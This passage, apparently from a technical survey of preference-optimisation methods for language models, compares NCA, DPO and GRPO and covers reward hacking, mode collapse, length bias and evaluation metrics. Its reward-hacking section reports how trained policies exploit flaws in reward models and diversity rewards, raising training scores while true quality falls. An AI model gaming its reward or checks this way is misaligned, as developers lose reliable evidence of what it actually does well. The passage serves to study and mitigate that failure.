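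The difference between NCA and InfoNCA was small in chat. In human comparisons against one-pair DPO, NCA won 59.4% and InfoNCA won 56.9%, but NCA scored lower on MT-Bench, 7.52 to 7.63. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, and when DPO is unstable. In their search over $\beta$ and $\tau$, DPO sometimes collapsed after moving far from the starting model, but NCA did not collapse.

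### Reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. The training score keeps rising while a better judge's score stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the typical course in a model trained against checklists. On a medical benchmark unlike the training data, the training-style score and a more reliable score both rose until about step 240, when the reliable score reached 31.2%. The training-style score then climbed to 72%, but the reliable score declined, and the model was worse after 600 steps than at step 240. In a parallel test on science questions, the reliable score fell 22 points from its peak.

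An inaccurate reward model doesn't always make the language model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so optimising against it is safe. Errors do damage when they favour answers that training can easily make more common, such as long or confident ones.

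How much optimisation a reward model can support depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average true reward can't rise by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2aM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference, $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $a$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit from $K$ exists because concentrating on answers $k$ standard deviations above average requires a divergence of about $k^2/2$. The limit from $M$ exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ random draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean.

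The divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies about 6.2 more units of KL. To test this, Aouad and colleagues labelled pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained smaller reward models on them, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the test is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

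If scores are normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policy's divergence from it is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2\tau^2)$. At the usual settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, with $\sigma=1$, that is 50, whereas choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a divergence of about 8. The figure of 50 is only nominal, because it requires scores ten standard deviations above the mean, which real scores don't reach. It still suggests that at these settings, stopping training limits how far the policy moves more than the penalty does. Raising $\beta\tau$ to 0.25 would lower the nominal divergence to 8.

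The theory also implies that the true reward falls, instead of leveling off, only if the reward model is overconfident about answers unlike those in its training data. If the reward model gave each answer its expected true reward given the data, a higher score would always mean a higher true reward on average.

Larger groups can make reward model errors more harmful. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one answer in 100 a score of 20. A group of two contains such an answer 2% of the time, and a group of 32 contains one 28% of the time. In those groups, the target puts almost all its weight on the faulty answer. The initial push toward that answer under forward KL is also larger, about 0.97 in a group of 32 compared with 0.5 in a group of two.

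*MO-GRPO* (2025) measured this kind of effect in English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. As the group size $G$ rose from 2 to 6, GRPO's readability score increased from 0.77 to 0.87, while its accuracy score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The larger groups gave GRPO more opportunity to exploit the sum of the two rewards, which were on different scales. When *MO-GRPO* put them on a common scale, accuracy stayed between 0.68 and 0.69.

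Changing the loss offers limited protection. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), true quality falls at high KL both in reinforcement learning and in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Forward KL limits the effect of any one error, but its optimum for a given reward is the same. Errors in the reward model can matter far more than the loss. For example, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from a learned reward model.

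*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that KL penalties, clipping and early stopping limit real improvement as well as exploitation of the reward model. The more direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's latest high-scoring answers and retrain the reward model on the results. Until the reward model is retrained, the best checkpoint is the one that an independent judge scores highest.

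### Loss of diversity

A policy can also become repetitive even when every reward is correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, all policies that write only correct answers score equally well. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among a hundred, so which kind of policy results depends on the course of training.

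Training on the average reward favours answers that were already common. Suppose a prompt has a common correct answer with probability 30%, a rare correct one with 3%, and a wrong one with 67%. If each answer has its own trainable logit, the gradient of the average reward for answer $i$ is $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$. Both correct answers have the same reward, but the common one's gradient is ten times as large. By the time the policy is correct 99% of the time, the common answer is 128 times as likely as the rare one, up from 10 times, and the rare answer's probability has fallen to 0.8%. A policy that matched a softmax target would keep the reference policy's ratio of 10 to 1, so at the same accuracy the rare answer would rise to about 9%.

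*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which removes the advantage of more probable outcomes. A KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference, not to prevent mode collapse as well.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured the same bias in a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GRPO raised the chance of proving a theorem in up to 16 attempts, but the trained model did worse than the original when given several hundred attempts. To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs in each group by their initial probability. Training had often made the most likely proofs more probable, but had almost never done so for the least likely ones.

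Their remedy, the *unlikeliness reward*, gives a correct answer

$$1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}}{G},$$

where rank 1 is the most probable completion in the group. Wrong answers still get 0. With 32 completions, the reward runs from 0.76 for the likeliest to 1 for the least likely. The method skips groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, so correctness still determines the direction of the update.

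A second remedy is to make more updates on each batch. The likely proofs soon reach GRPO's clipping limit, and later updates then raise only the unlikely ones. The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version proved with 32 attempts:

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
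| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline in success at many attempts but improved little on the starting model. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered success in one or two attempts, and training became unstable at four updates per batch.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Further updates on the problem can't extend what the model can solve, but they can narrow its answers. However, one success in eight is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate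 of 1% produces at least one success in 8% of groups of eight and would fail all 256 attempts 8% of the time.

Larger groups have had mixed effects. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), raising the group size from 4 to 16 raised the success rate by 0.4 points with one attempt and 1.9 points with 32. These results come from one training seed, and the larger groups used more completions. *Creative Priming* raised the group size from 8 to 64 for DGRPO, which rewards answers for being different. The measure of difference rose throughout, but the responses became less varied, which shows that a diversity reward can also be hacked.

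The unlikeliness reward suits problems with a reliable checker. With a reward model, an unlikely answer with a high score may be a good answer or a scoring error, and the extra reward would reinforce either one. A larger $\beta\tau$ is safer in that case.

### Length bias

The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over tokens, so it tends to grow with length. Suppose training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.02. At $\beta=0.1$, a 100-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.2 and a 500-token answer has 1.0. *Limite 1B* (2026) therefore used the average over tokens, with $\beta=5$. This is equivalent to using the sum with $\beta=0.05$ for a 100-token answer and $\beta=0.01$ for a 500-token answer.

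Averaging changes the policy that the loss aims for. If the averaged implicit rewards match the target in every group, then

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(s(x,y)-s_0(x)\big)}{\beta\tau}\right),$$

where the constant $s_0(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score above $s_0$ become more likely and the rest become less likely, and in both cases the effect is stronger for long answers. At $\beta=5$ and $\tau=1$, an answer one point above $s_0$ becomes $e^{20}$ times as likely if it has 100 tokens and $e^{100}$ times if it has 500. Averaging thus removes length from the comparison during training but brings it back into the optimum.

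*DPO Unchained* (2025) gives averaging a theoretical basis by treating the whole answer as one choice that summarises many token choices, but notes that the resulting formula may be biased. Results vary in practice. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding length normalisation significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper attributes this to the objective then rewarding average quality per token rather than the quality of the whole answer.

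Averaging log-probability over tokens can also introduce a shortcut. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) observe in *REFA* that this average usually rises as an answer gets longer. In a loss without a reference policy, the policy could therefore lower the score of bad answers by ending them early instead of learning what is wrong with them. Stored answers have a fixed length, so the policy can take this shortcut only through what it learns about when to stop. *REFA* penalises the probability of the end-of-text token in answers shorter than the longest in the group. With a reference policy, the rise with length appears in both models' log-probabilities and largely cancels.

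Some length bias comes from the reward model, not the loss. A length penalty doesn't fully remove the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which such a penalty shortened DPO's answers, but length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings. The correlation between length and implicit reward was weak on the training pairs but substantial on the policy's own answers, so developers should measure it on the policy's answers.

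### Measurements to keep

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ on held-out groups | whether the policy has learned score gaps that carry over to new prompts | errors in the scores, or a fall shared by the whole group |
| Reward from an independent judge | reward hacking | errors that the judge and the reward model share |
| Win rate against a fixed model | which model's answers people or a judge prefer | loss of diversity, or rare but serious failures |
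| KL from the reference policy | how far the policy has moved | whether the movement improved it |
| Entropy | a narrowing choice of tokens | whether different wordings express different ideas |
| Length | padding or answers cut short | whether the extra text is useful |
| Log-probability of the top answer | likelihood displacement | where the lost probability went |

The first measurement needs a baseline. In the four-score example, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is 0.439 before training, so a later value of 0.2 would mean the policy has closed about half the gap. For the top answer, it helps to record both the total drop and the largest drop in a single token, since a few tokens can account for most of the change.

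KL from the reference policy is most useful as a warning that training is going wrong. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), one GRPO run for a recommendation model diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL jumped from 0.6 to 47. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of a group's rewards had greatly amplified small differences between them. KL is also summed over tokens, so a change in completion length alone can raise or lower it.

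Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. They set two conditions:

- If two models each always write one fixed answer to a prompt, the evaluation must increase with the probability that people prefer the first model's answer.
- Prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers must each count in proportion to how often they occur.

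The second condition makes the result for any model an average over single pairs of answers, and the first determines what each pair contributes. The only evaluations that satisfy both have the form

$$\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{opp}}}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent and $h$ is any increasing function. Ordinary win rate uses $h(P)=P$.

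Accuracy at ranking stored pairs fails the second condition because the policy might never generate those answers. The DPO loss fails for the same reason. Both the loss and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ can improve while the policy shifts probability to bad answers outside the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

The theorem leaves $h$ open, and different choices can rank two policies differently. If Bradley-Terry holds, $h(P)=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ gives the policy's average reward minus the opponent's, so average reward is as well grounded as win rate. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above the opponent, while another scores 4 above half the time and 1.5 below the other half. The second has the higher average lead, 1.25 to 1, but the first has the higher win rate, 73% to 58%. A single overrated answer can also distort average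 reward much more than win rate.

The second condition also rules out any measure of diversity. It requires the value for a mixture of two policies to be the average of their separate values, but mixing two policies that each repeat a different answer produces a policy more varied than either. A developer who cares about variety needs a separate measurement, such as the number of distinct answers in a fixed number of samples, or pass@k where a program can check the answers.
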